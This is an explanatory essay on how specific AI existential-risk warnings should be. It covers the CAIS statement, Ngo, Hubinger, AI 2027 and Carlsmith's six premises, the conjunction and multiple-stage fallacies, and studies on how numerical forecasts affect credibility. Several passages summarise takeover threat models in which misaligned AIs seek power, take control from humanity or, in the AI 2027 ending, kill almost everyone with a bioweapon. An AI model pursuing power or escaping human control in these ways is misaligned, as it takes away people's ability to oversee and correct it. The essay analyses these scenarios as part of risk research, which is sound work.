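# How Specific Should a Warning Be? General Claims, Detailed Forecasts and the Criticism They Attract

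## What makes a risk claim specific, and what counts as a distraction

Risk communication means telling people about a danger so that they can judge it and decide what to do. Usually there is a record of past events to draw on, such as house fires or plane crashes. A catastrophe that has never happened has no such record, and whoever warns of it has to choose how much to say. They might say only that a technology could end in disaster, or they might name a year, give a probability and describe the events leading up to it. Detail gives readers more to learn from and check. It also gives critics more to attack, including points that may have little bearing on the main claim, which is the conclusion the person most wanted others to judge.

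People who warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction give very different amounts of detail. The warning in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is one sentence long. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, hold that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They do not specify how or when AI could cause extinction, or how likely it is.

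Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) adds a mechanism, but still no date or story. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can.) Ngo argues that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that people build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs pursue large-scale goals of their own that conflict with ours, and that they end up in control of humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a number and a deadline. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports his odds as ">10% within the next decade". People in the field call a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe their P(doom).

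At the most detailed end of the range, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a story month by month. A fictional company has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, by that December. In one of the two endings, as Eli Lifland retold it in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), the AIs kill almost everyone with a bioweapon in 2030.

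These are all warnings about existential risk, which means human extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The broader definition matters because Ngo's conclusion is loss of control, which people could survive while still losing nearly everything they might have built.

### Five dimensions of specificity

A claim is more specific the more possible outcomes it rules out. It can rule them out by stating what will happen, how likely it is, when and how it will happen, or who will be involved.

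| Warning | Outcome | Probability | Date | Path | Actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Extinction | None | None | None | None |
| Ngo | AIs control humanity's future | "Significant chance" | None | Four general steps | None |
| Hubinger, in Fox Business | AI kills all humans | Over 10% | Within a decade | AI that improves itself into superintelligence | None |
| *AI 2027*, "race" ending | AI kills almost all humans | A "best guess" among many possible futures | 2030 | Month by month | A US company, a Chinese rival, both governments |

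A general claim leaves the date, path and actors open. A detailed scenario describes a sequence of events leading to the outcome, offered as one way it could happen. Claims between these two can be hard to rank. For example, Ngo says more than Hubinger about why an AI would turn on people, but Hubinger says more about when, so neither warning is simply the more specific one. One claim is clearly more specific than another only when it includes everything in the other and adds to it.

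Probability differs from the other items on the list because it rules out opinions about the risk rather than outcomes. Hubinger's figure is incompatible with, for example, the view that the danger is one in a million, but it is compatible both with everyone dying by 2036 and with nobody dying.

### Precision, confidence, vividness and accuracy

Specificity is easy to confuse with other features of detailed warnings, such as precision. Precision is how fine-grained a stated number is, so 23.7% is more precise than "10 to 30%". It is a fairly small part of specificity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covers a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers put the chance that AI's dangerous capabilities produce a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 12%. That number is more precise than Hubinger's "over 10%", but "a catastrophic outcome" covers a much wider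 range of events than the death of every human being.

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from a group that works on the social effects of automated systems, lists "false precision" among the philosophical weaknesses of longtermist arguments about AI. The worry is that expressing a guess as a precise number makes it look like a measurement. This worry is reasonable, but it applies only when the speaker presents the number as firmer than it is.

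A speaker can also give a precise estimate without being confident in it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) split the case for AI takeover into six premises, gave each a probability, and arrived at about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith called this estimate "highly-unstable", and after a year of thinking had raised it above 10% by May 2022. New evidence would hardly change anyone's 50% estimate that a fair coin will land heads. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% P(doom) inside an AI lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People outside the labs hear it as they would hear a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash.

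Someone can be nearly certain of a general claim and still be guessing about the date. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, state without qualification that people will eventually build superintelligence. They also say they are highly uncertain about when and cannot confidently predict any particular year.

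*AI 2027* is named for the year its forecasters considered most likely at the time of publication, which was their mode. Their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened, and it can be far from the mode. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later years and "never". The mode is 2027, even though the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen that year, and the median falls in 2030.

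Vividness is how easily a reader can picture what a claim describes. Carlsmith has a two-sentence pitch for people with no time, which the research group AI Impacts quotes in its collection of arguments about AI risk: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." The image is easy to picture but gives no date, path or probability, and Carlsmith adds that the pitch is very far from airtight logic. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the "Automated Coder" milestone is specific but dull. It moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

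A claim's level of detail doesn't determine its accuracy, meaning whether it turns out to match the world. In August 2021 Kokotajlo published an earlier, rougher scenario, which by the *AI 2027* team's own account got many things wrong. But it correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. A claim can also be so general that nobody can tell whether it is accurate. One of ten arguments that AI Impacts lists is that AI will have very large impacts, and that large impacts raise the chance of large risks. The listed objection is that electricity production also has very large impacts, yet few people count electricity producers as an existential risk.

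### General and specific arguments

People who warn about AI usually give an argument rather than a single claim, and arguments also vary in how specific they are. *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance of shaping AI development*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do as much good as they can, gives two sample arguments. (Longtermists think that improving the far future is a key moral priority.) Both arguments begin with the premise that transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, could plausibly arrive this century.

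The specific argument then claims that if such AI arrives, something broadly like the scenario in Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is plausible, and that in this scenario humanity loses most of the value of its long-term future. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes the scenario in two parts. Machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, which could lead to a slow catastrophe. Training can also produce patterns that try to expand their own influence, and these could end in sudden breakdowns. Christiano thinks the usual picture, in which a malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, is probably wrong.

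The general argument goes from the arrival of transformative AI to the conclusion that shaping it is probably one of our best bets for making the long-term future go well, with no scenario in between. Someone could accept this and think that the real danger is war, or that we mostly risk missing an opportunity.

Most arguments fall in between, and the post's author places Ngo and Carlsmith there. Ngo focuses on AI takeover, which is one risk among several, and says many of the arguments would lose their relevance if the field moved away from machine learning. But Ngo doesn't commit to any one way a takeover would happen. Carlsmith names a year, 2070, but says the main arguments don't need the systems to arrive in any particular period, and doesn't treat a very sudden jump in AI capabilities as essential. One commenter objected that even Christiano's two stories, the post's "highly specific"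 sample, leave a good deal to the imagination, and they look quite general next to *AI 2027*.

The label matters for three reasons. First, the author had heard people dismiss the whole case for working on AI because experts disagree about which scenarios are plausible. That disagreement weakens arguments that depend on a particular scenario, but it does much less to weaken an argument that needs only some scenario to be plausible. Second, the author had heard people stay vaguer than they should about how AI leads to catastrophe at all. Third, the label affects what to do next, since a general argument supports a broad spread of projects while a specific one favours work on a specific failure. The author thinks the strongest case is fairly general, and regrets that newcomers mostly meet a narrower one about misaligned AI.

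Commenters under the post found a real problem with this. In one invented exchange, Alice persuades Bob that AGI will have a huge impact, so it is important to deal with it now. Bob starts worrying about racial discrimination and military AI. Alice then sets him to work on making AIs learn goals from human feedback, though nothing she said to persuade him supports that work. The commenter compared this to a motte and bailey, which means defending an easy claim and then acting as though one had defended an ambitious one. The post's author accepted that people convinced by a particular argument should work on that problem, but still thought a very general argument could come first, followed by careful thinking about what might go wrong. That seems fair as long as Bob hears the more specific argument before Alice assigns him the work.

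### The test for a distraction

Alice never settled which conclusion she was defending, so nobody can say whether a criticism is beside the point. Once the conclusion is clear, a simple test is to assume the critic is right about the detail and ask how far the probability of the main claim falls.

A detail is essential if the main claim would become much less probable if the detail turned out to be false, and incidental if the main claim would stay about as probable. One can estimate this with numbers, but words are enough to sort most cases. A distraction is criticism of an incidental detail that takes up the attention the main claim should get. Correcting a chip count in a footnote is not a distraction if the reader then argues about extinction. A criticism can be sincere and entirely correct and still be a distraction.

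Lifland told AXRP that by the time the bioweapon appears in *AI 2027*, the outcome is "overdetermined" because misaligned AIs, ones whose goals conflict with human goals, are already running everything, and the bioweapon is just the mechanism the writers picked. If he is right, the bioweapon is incidental, and a virologist who showed that it would not work would barely weaken the main claim. A similar detail is essential to another warning. When Axios reported on the biggest private fear of AI experts, almost all of them named a killer pathogen that someone makes with an AI's help. That warning would fail if AI couldn't help anyone make such a pathogen.

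To tell whether a detail is essential to a warning, it helps to ask what would replace it if it were wrong. The *AI 2027* team had to give its AIs particular goals, and Lifland recalled thinking the ones they chose were perhaps 10% or 20% likely. If those goals are wrong, the AIs would have others, many of them just as bad for people, so the exact goals are incidental. Misalignment is essential, because if a critic showed that training reliably gives AIs the goals their makers intended, no comparable danger would take its place.

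Someone giving a warning can abuse this by answering every refutation with "it could happen some other way". That answer is only as good as the other scenarios. AI Impacts notes that its ten arguments often don't point to independent scenarios or use independent evidence, so a critic who refutes one may have weakened several.

Dates are harder to classify. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's comment, wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and raised the possibility of a temporary ban on making models more capable, Fox Business reported. If a critic proved that superintelligence cannot arrive before 2060, the claim that AI could cause extinction would hardly change, but the case for a ban this year would be much weaker because there would be decades to work on safety first. The date is therefore incidental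 to the first claim but essential to the second, and Coxon made both. Someone who argues for emergency measures repeats Alice's mistake if they answer a criticism of the date by falling back on the claim that AI is dangerous eventually.

The size of the error also matters. The AI Futures Project argues that the world should prepare for superintelligence to come soon because it *might* come soon. Moving the best guess from 2027 to 2030 barely weakens that argument. To weaken it much, a critic has to show that an early arrival is very unlikely, which is much harder than showing that 2027 is too early.

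The other awkward case is an error that makes the author look careless. Suppose a long report on AI risk contains a botched sum in an appendix, and nothing in the main argument uses the result. The error is incidental to the argument, but it gives readers a reason to trust the author less on the parts they haven't checked. Such a mistake would matter little for Ngo's four steps, because readers can judge each step for themselves. It matters more for a bare estimate of "over 10%", where the speaker's judgement is most of the evidence. It matters less if other people reached the same conclusion independently, and much of the argument over AI risk is about whether they did.

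An unlikely detail is not a mistake if the writer has labelled it as a guess. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably needed more strange events, since real history has plenty of them, but told AXRP that each one "gives more ammo for critics". A critic who calls one of these events improbable is repeating what the writers already believed, so the criticism gives readers no new reason to think them careless.

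## Why added detail makes a claim less likely but more informative

Lifland was right that strange events in *AI 2027* give critics more to attack, because each event a writer adds lowers the chance that the whole story comes true. Under the conjunction rule of probability, two things can't both happen more often than either one happens, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A). For example, the claim that an AI company loses control of its AIs is true in every future where spies steal its best model and it then loses control, but also in futures where it loses control without a theft. That claim is therefore more likely to be true than one that includes the theft.

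The probability of a chain of events is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. If a scenario has five details, each 70% likely given the ones before, the probability of the whole scenario is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A reader could find every step believable, and the odds would still be about five to one against the whole scenario. With ten such details, the probability falls to about 3%.

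Some details lower a scenario's probability much less than others. If a scenario already has two superpowers racing to build superintelligence, adding that they spy on each other barely makes it less likely, because they almost certainly would.

### Why detailed stories can seem more likely

People often judge a more detailed claim to be more likely. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 undergraduates to estimate the chances of various events in the following year (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Half considered a massive flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. The other half considered an earthquake in California that caused a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very high answers) was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood. But California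 is in North America, so the second event cannot be more likely than the first.

Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, Tversky and Kahneman gave similar questions to 115 participants, most of whom worked as analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations at 0.47%, more than three times as high.

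The best-known example is about a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman call this error the conjunction fallacy. They argue that instead of judging probability, people judge how well a description fits a picture in their heads, or how well a cause explains an effect. An added detail can improve the fit even though it cannot raise the probability.

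The main objection is that people may have understood the question differently from the experimenters. Next to "bank teller and feminist", the plain "bank teller" could suggest a bank teller who is *not* a feminist, which would make the popular answer reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman tried to prevent this reading by changing the plain option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The error rate was then 57%, so misreading may explain part of the original result, but not all of it. It can't explain the flood and Poland results. As *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, points out, each group saw only one of the two statements, so nobody could have read one as excluding the other.

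People might also have answered a different question, such as how likely a flood is *if* there is an earthquake. Tversky and Kahneman think this raises people's estimates, but they found that it doesn't fully explain the error. In a question about a health survey, they asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. The second figure was higher than the first for 65% of respondents, who put it at 45% on average. When other students estimated how common heart attacks were *among* men over 55, they said 59%, so the people who made the error had not simply swapped one question for the other.

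The health survey also showed how to reduce the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, instead of what percentage, the error rate dropped from 65% to 25%, and to 11% when people first estimated how many of the men were over 55. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that many supposed biases disappear when questions are about frequencies. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins reviewed the dispute and sympathized with Gigerenzer's approach, but much less with the attempt to discredit the original findings. That view seems right for warnings about catastrophes. A writer could ask readers to imagine 100 possible futures and count the bad ones, but most warnings come as a single story, and people are much less used to counting futures than counting men.

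Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so their percentages don't measure how often people make this mistake in ordinary life. A more charitable reading of the flood result is that the first group's estimate was too low. Students asked about floods in North America may have thought only of rivers and hurricanes, and forgotten the cause mentioned in the other version. A detailed scenario can therefore reasonably raise someone's estimate of the general danger if it describes a route they had missed, but it would still be unreasonable to judge the scenario more likely than the general danger.

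### What a riskier claim gains

The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that scientists should look for informative theories rather than highly probable ones. A theory is more informative when it rules out more possible outcomes, which also gives scientists more chances to show that it is false. This makes it less probable but easier to test, and passing a test that it could easily have failed counts for more. Similarly, a warning chosen only for its high probability would tell readers almost nothing. "AI will cause serious trouble some day" is compatible with almost anything that happens next year, whereas "An AI will outperform the best human programmers by March 2027" can be shown to be false on a known date.

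A claim that is almost sure to be false isn't much use. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that an uncertain speaker might pick the message with the highest expected value, meaning how informative it would be if true, multiplied by the probability that it's true. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% can be more valuable than a forecast of 3% to 12%, even though the wider one is more likely to be right.

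Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, studied how people trade accuracy against informativeness. Graininess is how coarse or fine an estimate is. A coarse estimate is more likely to contain the true value but gives the listener less information. In three studies, participants ranked estimates by preference, and the rankings were consistent with people accepting some error in return for a more informative answer. For example, a friend who says dinner will be ready "between six and midnight" will almost certainly be right, but most people would rather hear "around seven", even if dinner is ready at twenty past.

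Yaniv and Foster (1997) argued that judging an estimate only by how often the truth falls inside the stated range ignores the person who has to use it. Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author use this trade-off between accuracy and informativeness to question whether people who give overly narrow estimates must be overconfident. Someone predicting who will win a party's nomination is more likely to be right if they name two candidates, but they may name only one because they are trying to give a useful answer.

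This is a fair defence of people who give details, but it also gives their audience a reason to be careful. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise to make their answers. Respondents often gave more precise answers than their own confidence justified, especially when they knew little. In that situation, any answer wide enough to be safe is too wide to be useful, so people have to give up either safety or usefulness. Some avoided the problem by saying "don't know" when that was an option. The respondents were answering from memory, but forecasters of superintelligence are in a similar position. A range from next year to the end of the century may be honest but too wide to help anyone plan, so a forecaster may give an exact date because they want to be useful rather than because they know a lot.

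### Putting numbers on the distraction test

The test for a distraction is how much the probability of the main claim, M, falls if a critic is right about a detail. The table gives three kinds of detail a critic might attack, assuming that M starts at 30%. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any warning.

| Detail | M at the start | M if the detail is false | M if the detail is true |
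|---|---|---|---|
| One scenario, 5% likely, that ends in M | 30% | 26% | 100% |
| A detail, 50% likely, that makes M more likely | 30% | 15% | 45% |
| A detail, 50% likely, that M requires | 30% | 0% | 60% |

The top row can be read as 100 equally likely futures. M happens in 30 of them, and 5 of those 30 follow the scenario. If a critic proves that the scenario is impossible, 95 futures remain, and M happens in 25 of them, or about 26%. Ruling out the entire scenario therefore lowers the probability of M, the main claim, by only about four percentage points. If the critic and everyone else spent the next month debating the scenario, it would distract them from the main claim.

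In the middle row, the detail, D, has a probability of 0.5. M is 45% likely if D is true and 15% likely if it is false, which averages to 30%. Refuting D therefore halves the probability of M, to 15%. D might be the claim that AIs can take over most AI research within a few years. If D were false, people could still lose control of AI, but they would have more time to notice the problem and fix it.

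In the bottom row, M cannot happen without the detail, so refuting the detail also refutes M. For example, an AI takeover requires someone to build an AI capable of taking over. A critic who proved that nobody ever will could ignore the rest of the argument.

The last column matters because the two results must average to the starting 30%, weighted by their probabilities. So if refuting a detail would lower M, confirming it must raise M. A writer therefore can't treat a detail as important evidence if it is confirmed but as a mere illustration if it is refuted.

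If a critic disproves five separate 5% scenarios that all end in M, the probability of M falls from 30% to about 7%, because only 5 of the remaining 75 futures contain it. Disproving a single scenario can also lower the probability by much more than four points if the critic's reason, such as that AIs can't make long-term plans, rules out many others too.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises were true, to reach his figure of about 5% by 2070. The systems he had in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They also make plans and understand how gaining power would help them.

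| Premise | Probability given the earlier ones | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
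| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

The exact product is 5.1%. Carlsmith was most doubtful about the third and fifth premises, giving each 40%. On the third, he thought fully safe systems would be very hard to make, but systems that behave well in the situations they actually encounter might not be so hard. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of permanently disempowering all of humanity.

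He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't quite fit the premises. For instance, somebody might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. We can now apply the distraction test to his argument. If the total is 6% or 7% and only 1 or 2 points come from outside the six premises, then learning that at least one premise is false would leave a risk of about 1% or 2%. The premises are therefore essential details, and criticizing one of them is not a distraction. Carlsmith similarly said he would feel "a *lot* less worried" if one of them turned out to be false, at least for the next half-century.

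Carlsmith's 5% was much less solid. When he used low and high estimates for the same six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He later revised the 5% to over 10%, which at least doubled it but stayed within the 1% to 40% range. Rohin Shah, writing in the *Alignment Newsletter*, estimated the premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, then thought one of his inputs was too low and moved to about 4%. Others thought all these figures were far too low. One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum post about the report, pointed out that a 5% chance of disaster means being 95% confident that there won't be one, which seemed like "an awful lot of confidence".

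### The dispute over multiplying stages

Some of these critics objected to the method as well as the numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky's main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* was a prediction by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump needed to get through and given each a 50% chance, which multiplies out to 1.6%. Trump, who went on to win the nomination, had passed four of them by the time Yudkowsky wrote. Silver's method gave him a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets implied 74%.

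Yudkowsky thinks that people who estimate an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages tend to make three mistakes. They don't adjust their estimates for later stages enough when they imagine that the early ones have happened. For example, a candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, and so more likely to win the fifth. They also forget that the outcome may be reachable without some of the listed stages. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list will make anything look unlikely. The Alignment Forum's entry *Multiple Stage Fallacy* adds that such an argument may be more persuasive to readers who know about the conjunction fallacy. They have learned to distrust long chains of stages, and may not ask whether the outcome really requires every stage.

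A critic who multiplied the probabilities of the events in *AI 2027* and called the result the probability of an AI catastrophe would be making the second mistake. The product would be tiny, but it would be the probability of that scenario alone, which its authors never thought was the only route to catastrophe.

Whether multiplying stages is a fallacy in itself is less clear. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities did assume the earlier steps had gone well, and that he had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. Before anyone called the method a fallacy, he wanted to see more cases where people had used it and whether it had helped. One reader partly defended Yudkowsky, pointing out that Kaufman's own figures gave only about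 a 3% chance that freezing someone and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did go well, the reader argued, something surprising must have happened, such as cryonics becoming a big and successful industry, and that would improve the odds at nearly every later step. Making that adjustment properly about 30 times in a row is hard.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, applied the criticism to Carlsmith. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he noted that someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain will give each premise about 50%. The combined probability is then 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith had offered both a three-premise and a six-premise version, and his 5% fell between those figures. Soares worried that the format had largely determined Carlsmith's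 estimate.

But Soares also put his own numbers into both versions and got 77% with three premises and 69% with six. The longer list lowered his estimate by eight points, and he suspected that he had fallen for the fallacy a little himself. The format therefore matters, but much less than the disagreement about AI, which no choice of format would resolve. Given powerful AI, Soares was 95% sure that making it safe would be much harder than making something unsafe and tempting, while Carlsmith put the probability at 35%.

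Soares's deeper complaint was that Carlsmith had treated catastrophe, rather than survival, as the outcome that needs many things to happen. To illustrate, he supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, and gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity might not need all three, because it could get lucky with less time or with worse researchers. If there is even a one-in-five chance of surviving when at least one of the three is missing, the overall chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 38%.

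Carlsmith also said that some claims do need many things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. The skill is in finding the steps that a claim depends on, and he thought three was close to the minimum for AI risk. Soares agreed that some arguments are like this and others aren't, so their remaining disagreement is about AI.

Soares set out his own case at more length in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), posted under the name So8res. "Disjunctive" means that any one of several routes is enough for ruin. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, arguing that survival needs governments, technical researchers and the leading AI organisations all to do well, and that a failure by any of them could be fatal. He acknowledged that this resembled the same fallacy in reverse, and accepted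 that the conditions are linked. A world that handles one of them well will probably handle the others well, so adding conditions can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. He thought that chance was small. A commenter called titotal objected that the argument also relies on an unlisted premise, that an early rogue AI would be nearly certain to defeat humanity. If that's right, a warning can appear to have many routes to disaster when all of them depend on one unstated step.

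The forum user TFD makes a related criticism in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, arguing that adding up many routes can inflate a total just as multiplying many stages can shrink one. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, each with a 2% chance. The true total is 20%, but someone who guesses 5% for each gets 50%, even though none of the ten guesses looks unreasonable. TFD notes that people rarely write this sum out and instead just say that the case is disjunctive, which hides the overestimate.

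Routes can overlap too. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) lists several advantages an AI scientist would have over human ones, including speed and mathematical ability, and says that many of them would each be enough for it to outperform people quickly. But if slow physical experiments hold science back, speed and mathematical ability would both help less than expected.

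## Stating risk as a number: credibility, error and the dispute over P(doom)

Carlsmith and Soares could see where they disagreed because both had written down probabilities. If they had only called the danger "serious" or "grave", they would not have learned that they were 60 percentage points apart on a single premise. Most people who hear a warning about AI, though, hear one figure from one person and have to decide how far to trust it. Psychologists have tested how numbers affect that trust, both when people first hear a forecast and after they learn the outcome.

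### Precise numbers and first impressions

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) suspected that people take a precise number as a sign of confidence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes their two experiments. In one, volunteers judged how confident other people were from the answers they had supposedly given to geography questions. They thought someone who answered "20.85 miles" was more confident than someone who answered "21 miles". In the other, a game like the television show *The Price Is Right*, players guessed prices after some audience members suggested round figures such as $60 and others suggested figures such as $63. When the players chose advisers for later rounds, they preferred the people who had been more precise.

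Extra decimal places seem to make risk estimates slightly less believable. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* reports an experiment in which roughly 3,400 people got a risk estimate from an online calculator, with or without decimal places. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average believability rating was 4.35 for whole numbers and 4.24 for numbers with one decimal place. The effect is tiny, since the number of decimals explained only about 0.3% of the variation in the ratings, but the result gives no reason to think that "12.3%" would make a more convincing warning than "12%".

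One explanation is that people consider how precise anyone could be about the subject, which psychologists call the congruence principle. The 2022 review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* says that the precision of an estimate should match the uncertainty of the outcome, and that a speaker who gives an exact prediction of something incalculable will seem less credible.

In *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, Rude, Fox and Hershfield tested how people's view of uncertainty affects whether they prefer a single number or a range. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and aleatory uncertainty from chance. They asked 299 people to compare two financial advisers predicting what a $2,500 investment would be worth in ten years. One adviser said $6,000 and the other said $5,000 to $7,000. The more people thought the return depended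 on chance, the more they favoured the adviser who gave a range. The same pattern held for builders' bids and climate projections, and the correlations for the three subjects were between 0.35 and 0.43.

To test whether perceived chance caused the preference, they changed how random the outcome looked. They showed 700 people a share's past performance, plotted to make its movements look either knowable or random. People who saw the random-looking version were more likely to prefer traders who gave ranges. Articles that described court settlements (367 participants) or weight loss (592 participants) as knowable or random also shifted people's choices in the expected direction.

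Their last experiment shows most clearly why people might want a range. They asked 199 people to rate five basketball fans who gave the total points in a game as exactly 203, as 200 to 205, or as one of three wider ranges. When the fans had already watched the game, participants preferred narrower answers, since a fan who remembers the score should be able to state it. When the fans were predicting a future game, participants preferred a moderately wide range, because an exact prediction was overconfident and "140 to 260" was almost uninformative.

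The risk from AI involves both kinds of uncertainty. More research could show what goals a training method produces, but no research could settle in advance who wins an election or whether a guard falls asleep. A listener who thinks experts ought to know the answer may therefore want a single figure, while another finds the same figure absurd. Listeners also react differently to confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who scored low on a test of reflective thinking took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who scored high tended to see it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed to justify it.

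A number has a much clearer advantage when it rests on evidence. In *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, people who read a numerical statement of how many scientists agree that humans are causing climate change estimated that agreement about 13 points higher than people who read a statement in words, and were about 20 points more confident in their estimates. But anyone can check a figure for scientific agreement by surveying scientists, and there is no comparable way to check a 10% chance of extinction.

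### When the unlikely event happens

Oppenheimer warned in InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* that people may lose trust in someone who speaks confidently and turns out to be wrong. That matters for risk forecasts because even a perfect forecaster will often seem to be wrong. If they say "20%" about a hundred events, about twenty should happen.

Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, studied how people judge an expert after something the expert called unlikely happens. In their first experiment, 291 people read about a volcanologist forecasting whether lava would reach a point 3.5 km from a volcano. The forecast described this as "unlikely", as "20% likelihood", or with a combination of the two. Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness, learned that the lava had gone further than 3.5 km, and then rated the expert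 again.

Ratings fell in every group, least for the expert who had said only "20% likelihood" and most for the one who had said only "unlikely". The wording of the forecast explained about 8% of the variation in how far ratings fell, after allowing for participants' skill with numbers. Combining words and numbers didn't reliably help. Ratings fell significantly more for "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than for the number alone, so adding a figure in brackets doesn't undo the effect of the word before it.

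The second experiment, with 243 people, used a flood or a forest fire and added a range, "10–30% likelihood". Both numerical forecasts again did better than "unlikely", and they did not differ significantly from each other. The third, with 246 people, compared "20%", "15–25%" and "10–30%", and again found no significant difference. Somebody who believes a risk is between 10% and 30% therefore seems to lose little by saying so.

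The wording affected reputation, but it had no significant effect on whether people would evacuate a city and no consistent effect on what they would pay for insurance. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2017) found in *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* that it also had no effect on credibility before the outcome was known. The advantage of numbers therefore appeared only afterwards.

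Jenkins and colleagues thought the reason was that "unlikely" draws attention to the event *not* happening, so when it does happen, the expert seems to have predicted the wrong outcome. "20% likelihood" mentions the chance that it will happen, which makes the outcome less surprising. If they were right, "unlikely" should have the advantage when the event doesn't happen. They couldn't test this because the forecasts in their experiments always seemed wrong.

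Two later experiments filled that gap. In the first, 258 people read about a financial adviser who said a share was "unlikely" to rise substantially, or had "about a 20% chance" of doing so. Other participants read "likely" or "about a 70% chance". They imagined following the advice, then learned whether the share had risen or fallen. The second experiment repeated this with 601 people and chances of 25% and 75%. The table gives the differences in the adviser's credibility in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual ratings varied.

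| Forecast and outcome | More credible format | Difference in first experiment | Difference in second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability, and the share rose | Number | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Low probability, and the share fell | Words | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| High probability, either outcome | No significant difference | – | – |

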